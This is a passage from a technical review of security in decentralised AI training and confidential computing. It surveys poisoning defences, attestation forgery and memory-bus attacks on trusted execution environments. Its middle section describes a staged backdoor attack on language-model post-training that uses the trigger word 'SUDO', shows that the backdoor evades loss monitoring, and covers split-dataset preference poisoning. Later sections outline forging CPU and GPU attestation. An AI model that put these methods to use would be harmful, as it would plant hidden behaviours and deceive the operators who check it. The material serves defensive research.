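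The experiment has weaknesses beyond its choice of attacks. The paper does not state how many of the 100 participants were malicious, which makes it hard to compare the results with the rules' theoretical limits. It also reports accuracy of 84–89% for Krum in two tests on a dataset where no other method exceeded 70%, which looks like an error.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, monitoring made training 9–20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server checked each log in less than seven milliseconds.

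### Secure aggregation and its conflict with inspection

Robust rules require each participant's individual update, which can reveal private data. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have updates of 2, 3 and 7. Each pair agrees on a random number, which is 50 for Ana and Ben, 10 for Ana and Cara, and 20 for Ben and Cara. Ana sends 2 + 50 + 10 = 62, Ben sends 3 − 50 + 20 = −27, and Cara sends 7 − 10 − 20 = −23. The random numbers cancel when the messages are added, leaving 12, the sum of the true updates. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a huge range so that each message on its own looks like noise. They also need a way to remove leftover random numbers when a participant disconnects before the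 round ends.

If Cara lies and submits −100 instead of 7, the server receives only another random-looking number, so it cannot take a median or find the outlier. Sen and Dasgupta describe this as a trade-off between privacy and the ability to detect malicious behaviour.

Cryptographic protocols can reconcile the two for simple rules. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a protocol for a scheme in which each participant sends only a plus or minus sign for each weight. The protocol computes a group's majority sign without revealing any individual vote. In the earlier example with five participants, the liar's −100 becomes a single minus sign, and the other four outvote it. However, the scheme also discards the size of every honest change.

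A TEE on the server is a more general solution. Participants check its attestation quote and send it encrypted updates, and the TEE applies any robust rule inside its protected memory and releases only the result. This shifts the risk to the server's operator, who controls what enters the TEE and when it restarts.

According to *DIST-FL* (2026), such an operator can replay a round to expose a participant's update. If the TEE adds up the updates of Ana, Ben and Cara, and the operator then restores its earlier state and makes it add up only Ana's and Ben's, the difference between the totals is Cara's update. The operator can also give malicious participants more weight by choosing who enters a round. Genuine attestation does not prevent either attack, because the TEE runs the approved program in both cases. *DIST-FL* spreads the job over several TEEs, which keep a shared rollback-resistant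 record and agree on the list of inputs. The paper tests this design with Intel SGX on 50 cloud machines and up to 3,400 participants, and reports that it stopped these attacks at a practical speed.

### The survey's tests of defences

Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) surveyed blockchain-based decentralised AI in *SoK* and tested some of the defences they listed, running all the tests on one laptop.

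The data poisoning experiment used a small classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Between 0.5% and 5% of the training images were stamped with a white 3 × 3 pixel square and labelled as sneakers. The table shows how often the finished model labelled other stamped images as sneakers, averaged over three runs.

| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 2% | 5% | Accuracy on normal images |
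|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 91–92% |
| Spectral filtering | 95.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 91–92% |
| MixUp | 98.1% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 92% |
| DP-SGD | 51.3% | 83.4% | 90.4% | 98.0% | 83–85% |
| Spectral filtering and DP-SGD | 87.0% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 88% |

Spectral filtering removes images that cluster suspiciously in the model's internal representation. It discarded 1% of the data, apparently mostly clean images. MixUp trains on blends of pairs of images. DP-SGD limits the influence of each image and adds noise, which also provides differential privacy. It was the only defence with a large effect, but it roughly tripled the training time and lowered accuracy by seven or eight points.

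The backdoor worked on at least 92% of images under MixUp, so there is little support in Lui and colleagues' results for their suggestion that light methods such as MixUp may be more practical. No defence helped much when 5% of the data was poisoned.

Another test concerned participants who submit someone else's work to collect a reward. In this case they stole an adapter, a file of about 10 megabytes that adjusts a large language model to a task. The team tried four defences: watermarks, a protocol in which participants commit to their work before revealing it, records of the training process, and zero-knowledge proofs. All four caught every theft, but watermarking raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) from 1.710 to 1.924. The defences took between 0.18 seconds for the zero-knowledge proof and 6,247 seconds for the commitment protocol. The proof probably covers only a narrow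 fact about the adapter, since Solberg's Sable takes far longer to prove a single request to a language model.

The team also simulated people who copy a proposed training task and submit it first. This happened to 4.4% of tasks without a defence and to none with a commitment protocol, though the average delay rose from about one second to 4.6 seconds.

The model extraction test is weak evidence about the defences because the attack failed even without one. The attacker trained a copy on the target's answers to 500 queries. With no defence, the copy reached 15.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the target and 10% for random guessing among ten kinds of clothing. With the defences, it reached 13–20%.

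The survey recommends robust secure aggregation and attestation, but its experiments do not test either of them or altered updates. Its poisoning test used one model and one pool of data, with no separate participants.

### Poisoning decentralised language-model training

Large language models raise a further problem because they often do not fit on one participant's machine. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes activations forward to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. Machines that hold the same stage can still average their updates, but machines at different stages compute different things, so robust rules cannot compare their outputs.

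Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested what an attacker can do by controlling one stage of a model. Several of them work at Gensyn, a company building a decentralised computing network. They split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage, so it could not read the text or choose the training data.

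The attack has two phases.

1. Before the training starts, the attacker takes the public base model and trains only the second stage to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contains the word "SUDO". Subtracting the original weights from the result gives a backdoor vector, the change that creates this behaviour.
2. During the shared training, the attacker adds a tenth of this vector to its own stage every 25 steps. After ten additions, the stage contains the whole vector.

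The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that included the trigger word, compared with 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. The loss on finance conversations barely changed, so a developer watching it would not notice the attack. After safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests. Adding the whole vector at the start was less effective because safety training erased the backdoor.

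The attacker needs to know the base model and which of its layers they will hold, but open networks generally have to use public models, and an attacker can prepare a vector for each possible stage. The study covers one small model and one dataset and tests no defences. Attestation should stop this attack as long as the hardware is not compromised, since adding the vector is not part of the approved program.

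Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tested a defence that needs no special hardware. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops decentralised training. They place trusted verifiers between the stages, and each verifier keeps a running average m of the activations that pass through it:

mₜ = 0.9 · mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · (average of the current activations).

The verifier measures how far each machine's activations lie from this average and flags those outside the usual range. It does the same for gradients. A machine loses its place after five violations, or after a single extreme one.

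In the main tests, 128 simulated machines trained a model with 600 million parameters, divided into 16 stages of eight machines each. Two machines in each stage were malicious. When the malicious machines sent zeros instead of activations, the loss rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without the defence but was 3.81 with it. The verifiers missed every malicious machine that only flipped the signs of gradient values, but these attacks did less harm, producing losses of 3.89 to 3.99.

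With three malicious machines in each stage and a mixture of attacks, the verifiers caught 87–92% of the attackers. Between 8% and 18% of the machines they flagged were honest. That many false alarms would be a serious problem in a network that confiscated deposits from flagged machines. On a model with four billion parameters, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, versus 3.67 without an attack.

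The defence relies on strong assumptions. The verifiers and the machines that hold the first and last layers must be honest, everyone must behave during the first 1,000 steps, and each stage must have an honest majority. The experiments guaranteed these majorities by placing a fixed number of attackers in each stage, but an open network would have to assign machines at random. If each machine had an independent 25% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of the 16 stages lacked an honest majority would be about 86%. Larger stages would reduce this risk.

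Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle for the verifiers to detect do little damage, as measured by the loss. But Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor barely changed the loss and still caused the model to answer most harmful requests. The attacks in the *SENTINEL* tests all aim to disrupt training, so it is uncertain whether the verifiers would catch a backdoor added in small steps.

Neither monitoring nor attestation would stop participants who supply poisoned text. Language models are usually fine-tuned on example answers and then trained on people's preferences between answers, often with data from different sources. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who separately poison the two datasets. With DPO, a common method of preference training, splitting a fixed amount of poisoned data between the datasets worked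 better than putting it all in one. With PPO, another common method, the attack succeeded only when both datasets were poisoned. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore approve both and still end up with a compromised model.

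## Laboratory attacks with physical access to the server

Attestation rejected every tampered update in the federated-learning tests, but those tests assumed that nobody could forge a quote. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks on server processors that undermine this assumption: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. In each, the attacker opens the server and fits an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module that observes or alters the traffic. The attacks work because Intel and AMD left two protections out of their server processors, and none of them breaks the encryption algorithm.

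### What server memory encryption leaves out

When a program writes data P to memory address a, a server TEE stores the ciphertext

C = E(K, a, P),

where K is a key that stays on the chip. The address is part of the calculation, so the same data looks different at two addresses. Nothing in the formula changes over time, which makes the encryption deterministic.

The older SGX for personal computers added a value v that changed with every write:

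C = E(K, a, v, P).

Rewriting the same data then produced a new ciphertext. SGX also kept the values of v under its integrity tree, so the processor could detect when someone had restored an old block along with its old v. This gave the PC version of SGX memory freshness.

The tree adds more overhead as memory grows. If each checksum covers eight blocks below it and each block of data is 64 bytes, protecting 512 megabytes takes eight levels of checksums and protecting a terabyte takes twelve. A single read may require the processor to fetch and check several of these checksums. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped the PC design to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A server needs the higher limit to hold a large language model.

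Dropping the changing value v threatens confidentiality, because someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated data. Dropping the tree threatens integrity, because someone who can interfere with the traffic can make the processor accept old data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Adding v back would not be enough if it sat in ordinary memory without a tree, because an attacker could restore an old block and its old v together, and the block would decrypt correctly.

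### Reading a key from encrypted traffic

A passive attacker only watches the traffic. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues watched the unencrypted memory addresses and worked out which parts of memory a protected program was using. Estimates from that period put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues write that projects relying on TEEs often cited this cost to argue that physical attacks were confined to specialist laboratories.

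WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed on 30 September 2025, weakened that argument. It targeted SGX on Intel servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two generations now common in servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the equipment at under $1,000 and the time to obtain a signing key at under 45 minutes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that someone could build such a device "in environments with only basic electrical tools".

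Intel describes the method as a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext. It works on data with few possible values. If a secret is one of 16 values and the attacker knows the ciphertext of each value at the secret's address, the attacker can identify the secret from its ciphertext.

Digital signatures produce exactly this kind of data. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer combines a permanent private key d with a secret number k that it uses only once. The signature on a message with hash h consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

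s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod n

and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

d = r⁻¹ (s·k − h) mod n.

An attacker cannot feasibly guess a 256-bit k all at once, but signing software splits k into small pieces and looks up a precomputed value for each. With four-bit pieces, k has 64 pieces with 16 possible values each, and the attacker can use the dictionary to identify each piece in turn.

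Code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret does not protect against the attack here, because the attacker observes the encrypted values, not when or where the program reads them.

### TEE.fail and newer servers

In October 2025, the same groups extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment.

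The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as access to the hardware, because the interposer covers only one of the server's many memory channels and the attacker must direct the relevant data to that channel. TEEs are meant to withstand a hostile operating system, so requiring control of it does not put the attack outside their software threat model. According to the Ritual employee's post, the attack takes about 15 minutes. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reproduces an account that calls it a "three-minute attack", a figure that may include only the installation.

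The main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel-signed program that holds a key specific to each machine. This key certifies the attestation key that signs the machine's quotes. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on this key, so attacking one enclave broke both. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust, after watching it sign a single quote. They could then create and certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for software running without protection. In one demonstration, a quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at the highest level.

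The attack also worked on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. These have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext, but it has no effect on the interposer, which reads the ciphertext outside the processor. The team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though its code was written to avoid timing leaks. Unlike the Intel result, which undermines attestation itself, the AMD result exposes the secrets of a program inside the virtual machine.

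Chuang and colleagues took a key directly from the enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts inside SGX. They did not attack Intel's keys, so better protection for Intel's signing enclave would not have solved the problem.

### From a CPU key to a false claim about a GPU

Most AI work runs on GPUs, which have their own signing keys and attestation reports. TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads outside any TEE, without extracting NVIDIA's key.

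1. The attacker extracts the certification key from one Intel server.
2. On any computer, the attacker signs a TDX quote that contains the measurement the relying party expects.
3. A genuine GPU in a different computer, running in confidential mode, produces a valid signed report. The attacker presents it alongside the forged quote.
4. The relying party finds valid signatures from Intel and NVIDIA, and sends its prompt or the key to its weights. The operator runs the workload on an unprotected machine and can read everything.

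An attacker who forges the CPU's quote can present a genuine report from a GPU that isn't attached to the machine doing the work. Normally, the approved software in the confidential virtual machine collects the report from the GPU attached to it. But only the CPU's quote shows that this software is running, so if the quote is forged, the relying party can't tell whether the GPU belongs to that machine.

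Targon places the GPU's report inside the TDX quote. This protects against an operator who swaps reports, but not against one who can produce Intel's signature, a case that Targon's threat model rules out.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the deception on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software inside TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to write and run code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Users of either application would have seen both the CPU and the GPU pass the check.

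### Why one machine can expose a network

A relying party that accepts any valid quote trusts every processor that Intel considers genuine and up to date. An attacker can extract a key from a machine that has never been part of the network and use it to forge a quote carrying any measurement. Adding honest operators does not help, because the attacker can buy a suitable server and does not need a corrupt operator.

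The damage then depends on what the network shares with an attested machine. Secret Network gives all its validators the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues needed to compromise only one enclave to obtain it and break the confidentiality of every contract. The WireTap team had already achieved a similar result on Secret Network's test network. They joined with a forged quote, and the network sent them its consensus seed, a secret reserved for attested machines.

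A marketplace like Targon limits the loss somewhat because each virtual machine has its own disk key. A forged quote would expose the customers whose jobs reach the attacker's machine but would not automatically unlock disks elsewhere. If a network gives the same private model to every server, a single forged quote would expose the model.

Intel can withdraw trust from a processor if it learns that someone has stolen the processor's key. But a quote signed with a stolen key looks like any other, so an attacker who avoids attention might keep using the key. Networks could instead accept only particular processors whose location they know, which would make a key from an unknown server useless.

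### Changing memory instead of reading it

Battering RAM and DDRop use active interposers, which change what happens in memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM in September 2025. It works on DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP, and KU Leuven says the interposer costs under 50 euros.

A processor protects memory by controlling which software may use each address. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same physical location in the memory module, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. Intel says this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to protected memory on SGX, from which they could also obtain attestation keys.

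The team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM attacked AMD's TEE with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD released software fixes, which Battering RAM bypassed. KU Leuven attributes the bypass to a weakness in the hardware design, which software cannot easily repair.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is a partial defence against this kind of attack. The processor stores a keyed checksum with the data and can detect changes made without the right key. Intel lists the mode for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which use DDR5, so it does not protect the DDR4 servers on which Battering RAM was demonstrated.

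#### DDRop

DDR5 sends commands to memory in a different format, which makes Battering RAM's manipulation of addresses impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits the lack of freshness in another way. Its interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it.

Suppose a program stores the number 5 at an address and later replaces it with 6. If the interposer discards the second write, the next read returns the old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly to 5.

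The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 if someone builds ten, not counting research or assembly labour. Installation takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the firmware settings, as TEE threat models allow. The attack affects Intel TDX, the server version of SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP. DDRop runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, either of which a careful operator might notice.

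The most serious results concern TDX, which keeps its page tables (the records of which physical memory each virtual machine may use) encrypted and under the control of trusted firmware. When the firmware creates a new table, it first writes empty entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded those writes, so the table kept old data that they had prepared, and their own virtual machine could then reach any physical address in memory.

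- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the hypervisor may read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status was unchanged. This worked only in TDX's default mode, which lacks the cryptographic checksums.
- They started their own virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This also works with cryptographic integrity switched on.

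The second attack still works in the stronger mode because the attacker alters a virtual machine they control, under its own key. The checksum can confirm that the data was once valid under that key, but not that it is the latest version. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that integrity checks do not protect attestation unless they also verify freshness.

This result also matters most for decentralised AI, because an operator who rents out machines starts the virtual machines and can use a false launch measurement to pass off modified software as the approved image. The operator does not need to steal a key, so replacing stolen keys would not stop the attack. Rechecking every 72 minutes would return the same false measurement each time.

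For AMD, the narrower claim is that the attack can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

The table compares the four attacks.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
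|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Platforms | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 |
| Protection missing | Ciphertext that changes with each write | Memory freshness and control over aliased addresses | Ciphertext that changes with each write | Memory freshness |
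| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Time and access | Under 45 minutes with the server | Limited access to the motherboard | About 15 minutes, plus control of the operating system | Minutes to install, plus control of the hypervisor and firmware settings |
| Main result | SGX attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory | Intel certification key; program keys on AMD | Another customer's memory; false TDX measurement |
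| Fix for existing chips | No microcode fix | No easy fix | No microcode fix from Intel; AMD plans none | Cryptographic integrity stops the debug attack but not the false measurement |

Intel has told researchers that it cannot change the memory-encryption engine through microcode, the updatable low-level software in a processor, so buyers would have to wait for new chips. Chip makers would still need to provide freshness for terabytes of memory at an acceptable speed, which Chuang and colleagues describe as a problem for further research.

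### How far the laboratory evidence goes

All four attacks begin with someone physically modifying a server. None is evidence that a hacker can break a TEE over the internet, though once DDRop is installed, the attacker could presumably do the rest remotely. A single visit by a technician, or a modified memory module in the supply chain, might therefore have lasting effects.

The researchers worked on machines they controlled. The TEE.fail team tested an instance of BuilderNet that handled no real money. BuilderNet assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX. The team showed that a malicious operator could extract the instance's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They did not show that anyone had exploited this vulnerability in the design.

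The experiments are not evidence that criminals or governments have used these attacks. The absence of known cases is weak reassurance, because a forged quote passes the customer's check and, according to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace.

DDRop took nine researchers from four institutions, so it was also harder to develop than the $159 price of its parts suggests. Repeating it is much easier because the team has published the board designs, the firmware and the attack code. Buyers of confidential computing should care more about the difficulty of repeating the attack, because that is what later attackers will face.

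These attacks did not break the encryption between GPUs or read a GPU's internal memory. TEE.fail got around those protections by running the work elsewhere. The protections still help a developer who loads weights into an attested confidential GPU, if the CPU's evidence is genuine and nobody has tampered with the server.

### The vendors' exclusion and the two settings

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but say that their products were never meant to stop them. Intel points to its 2021 paper describing the limits of its server memory encryption, and has declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation.

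The vendors disclosed this limit before the attacks. Yet De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the server. These positions are consistent only if the provider's administrators are treated as adversaries while its building and technicians are trusted.

That division is reasonable in a large data centre, where administrators rarely handle the machines. An attacker would need to get past guards and access controls, open a particular server and also control its software. The Ritual employee argues that an interposer attack is "loud" because several people would have to cooperate, and that a government could more easily make a legal demand. DDRop weakens this argument somewhat, since a small board that takes minutes to fit and does not slow the server is harder to notice. KU Leuven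 mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance as possible routes. Still, a customer who knows its machine is in such a building has good reason to consider these attacks unlikely.

An ordinary quote does not prove that a machine is in a guarded data centre, because someone at home with a stolen key can imitate such a machine. Customers therefore need other evidence of the machine's location, and even customers of a careful provider are exposed if their software accepts any valid quote.

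When an anonymous operator owns the server, the exclusion of physical attacks removes the guarantee the design relies on. The operator controls the hypervisor and has unlimited time with the hardware, with no guard or colleague to report them. The attack equipment costs far less than a server with several data-centre GPUs. The 2025 experiments showed that physical control, which Targon's operators have, can be enough to forge a quote. TDX still stops operators who have only software tools, but customers cannot tell whether their operator is one of them.

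The WireTap team drew the same conclusion for open networks: "We recommend not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". A network that needs only correct answers can let anyone join and rely on output checks instead.

Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A cloud company can do this and let customers judge its buildings and reputation. An anonymous operator could truthfully do the same, but it would prove only that the server belongs to someone the customer does not know.

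## Laboratory attacks through firmware, drivers and management networks

The memory-bus attacks all begin with someone opening a server. Most people who run servers work remotely, and a remote administrator can still replace the motherboard's firmware, choose the hypervisor and restart the machine. An outsider who steals that administrator's password, or breaks into the separate network that data centres use for maintenance, gains the same powers.

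TEEs are meant to withstand attackers who work through firmware, drivers and management networks, so chip makers respond to these attacks differently than to physical ones. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, a physical attack, but it has released fixes for software attacks on the same product.

### Fabricked and the unlocked memory routing

AMD's server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the interconnect determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The motherboard maker's firmware sets some of these rules each time the machine starts, because the maker knows what it has connected to the board.

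AMD's threat model treats that firmware as hostile and relies instead on a small security processor, which runs AMD's own signed code, launches confidential virtual machines and produces their attestation reports. The security processor also fills in a table in main memory that records who may use each 4-kilobyte page. The hardware checks this table to keep the hypervisor out of customers' virtual machines.

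*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich (2026), describes how modified motherboard firmware could defeat the table. The paper assumes an attacker who controls the firmware and the hypervisor but has no physical access. The attack combines two faults.

- The motherboard firmware should ask the security processor to lock the routing rules before the operating system starts. The security processor never checked that the lock was on, so modified firmware could skip the request.
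- When an ordinary processor core writes to main memory, the interconnect ignores the rules meant for devices. When the security processor did the same, the interconnect applied the device rules first.

A hypervisor could send the security processor's writes to an address with no device behind it, where they disappeared. AMD's protection then appeared to start normally, but the access table still held whatever the hypervisor had left there. DDRop similarly discards writes to Intel's page tables, but it needs a circuit board in the memory slot.

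The researchers also used their control of the table to forge attestation reports. They started an approved virtual machine, copied its launch measurement, then started a modified one and substituted the copied value. The security processor signed a report containing the false measurement every time. In a second attack, they switched a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and write its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and over 1,006 trials the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The customer's software cannot detect the failed attempts or the change of mode.

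Some motherboards accept only firmware that their maker has signed, which would stop an intruder who had taken over just the hypervisor. But AMD's design does not require such a board, and the researchers used one that accepts modified firmware. An anonymous operator who buys a server can also choose a board that accepts modified firmware.

Schlüter and colleagues ran the attack on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. They had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they avoided rented cloud machines because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines.

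#### AMD's fix

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing lock check in the security processor's firmware. Its summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes covers the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which span Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD released the server fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025.

AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality. That rating looks too low, because the debug-mode attack let the researchers read a customer's memory.

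Schlüter and colleagues expect a lock check to stop Fabricked if the security processor also updates its internal map of memory after locking the rules. They could not tell whether the unusual routing order is a firmware mistake or a hardware fault that only a new processor would fix.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), from ETH Zurich, exploits the interconnect in another way. The attack changes the addresses of internal components, such as the one that manages power, and makes the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), compromised the access table on all three processor generations. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the team behind Fabricked, argues that the configuration involves dozens of components and that nobody can test it exhaustively. More faults of this type are therefore likely.

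Nobody has shown an equivalent attack on Intel TDX, in which Intel's own signed code checks the configuration. Schlüter and colleagues could not test TDX because Intel does not document the mechanism. They cite a review by Google's Project Zero security team that found no weakness to malicious firmware but complained about the missing documentation.

### BadAML and code in the configuration tables

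An operating system learns what hardware it is running on from tables in a format called ACPI. In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables. They can contain small programs, written in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the guest's kernel runs as it configures the machine.

*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed, on both Linux and Windows, that a malicious host can use these programs to insert its own code into the kernel of a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption does not prevent the attack because the guest itself writes the code, so the processor treats the write as an authorised program using its own memory.

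Whether attestation reveals the attack depends on what the measurement covers. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reproduces a security notice for Contrast, a tool for running confidential containers. The notice lists Contrast's AMD SEV-SNP platforms as affected, including one with GPUs. According to the notice, Contrast's Intel TDX platform is safe because the virtual machine's firmware hashes the tables into a register, RTMR 0, which appears in the quote.

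Takekoshi and colleagues say that the attack is independent of the processor's architecture and bypasses attestation. This is compatible with TDX recording the tables in RTMR 0 if relying parties often ignore that register. The register exposes altered tables only when someone compares it with an expected value, and legitimate tables can differ between machines with different hardware. To detect altered tables, a network such as Targon, which uses TDX, would need its broker to check RTMR 0.

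To block the attack, Takekoshi and colleagues added a sandbox to the guest's own software that confines AML programs to unencrypted memory, where the customer keeps no secrets. It worked on 18 configurations of cloud virtual machines. The sandbox made each memory access by an AML program 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but these accesses are few and occur mostly during start-up.

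*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Contrast's developers reproduced the attack, so the evidence does not come only from the original team. Contrast now uses a similar sandbox. Foing, in *[PATCH] ACPI*, proposed a comparable guard for the main Linux kernel in April 2026. Whoever keeps the list of approved images also has to remove the unpatched image from it.

### Old drivers and kernels

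Lui and colleagues warn in their survey of decentralised AI that an operator can defeat a GPU's confidential mode by running the GPU with an older driver or kernel. The driver handles the encrypted session with the GPU and the kernel controls the driver's memory, so a known bug in either could expose the data without an attack on the GPU itself. The old version still has a valid signature, as outdated device firmware does.

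This is a warning rather than an experimental result. It is plausible because software makers usually publish what they have fixed, so an attacker can learn which old version to install.

NVIDIA's attestation service catches a downgrade only if its manifest of known good values covers the downgraded file and excludes the flawed version. If the launch measurement includes the kernel but the driver loads later from a disk the operator can edit, the operator could replace the driver without changing the measurement. Targon's encrypted disk should prevent this, as long as the operator cannot obtain the disk key.

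### Changing a model's answers from the management network

A data-centre server usually contains small computers besides its main processor. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff restart and repair the server remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network traffic and can often access the server's memory directly. An attacker who has no account on the server can get in through either.

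On 29 October 2026, the firmware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of such an attack. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents it as joint work with NVIDIA. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform and greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the compromised hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

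The attacker has to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings on the server must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools and so has an interest in the threat, agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks that use a device's direct access to memory. The main novelty is that they target a model's behaviour.

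Attackers can realistically reach this position. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes how an Eclypsium researcher bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, installed malicious start-up code and attacked the host's memory from there. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMCs and built nine working exploits. Cybersecurity News reports that in June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a BMC flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw, reportedly the first in a BMC to make the list, let attackers bypass the login remotely.

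#### Whether confidential mode would have stopped it

The CNN report does not establish whether the test server ran in confidential mode, which is designed to block the route through the DPU. AMD's access table applies to devices as well as software, so the hardware should refuse a DPU's attempts to use a confidential virtual machine's memory. Confidential mode should also prevent the rest of the server from accessing the weights once they are on the GPU. NVIDIA describes the design this way, but an experiment with the mode switched on would be much better evidence.

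A compromised BMC is harder to rule out because it can also update the motherboard's firmware. On an AMD server without the Fabricked fix, an attacker might use it to install firmware that leaves the memory routing unlocked, but would also need to control the hypervisor.

Without confidential mode, a network could still detect the altered answers by rerunning some requests on other servers. EigenAI's verifiers load their own copy of the model, so their output would differ from that of a server with altered weights. But the operator would lose the deposit even if an outsider had changed the weights.

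### How a relying party learns that firmware is out of date

A fix for the security processor helps a remote customer only if the customer can tell which machines have installed it. AMD's attestation uses version numbers to show this.

1. AMD gives the corrected firmware a higher security version number and publishes the minimum that relying parties should demand.
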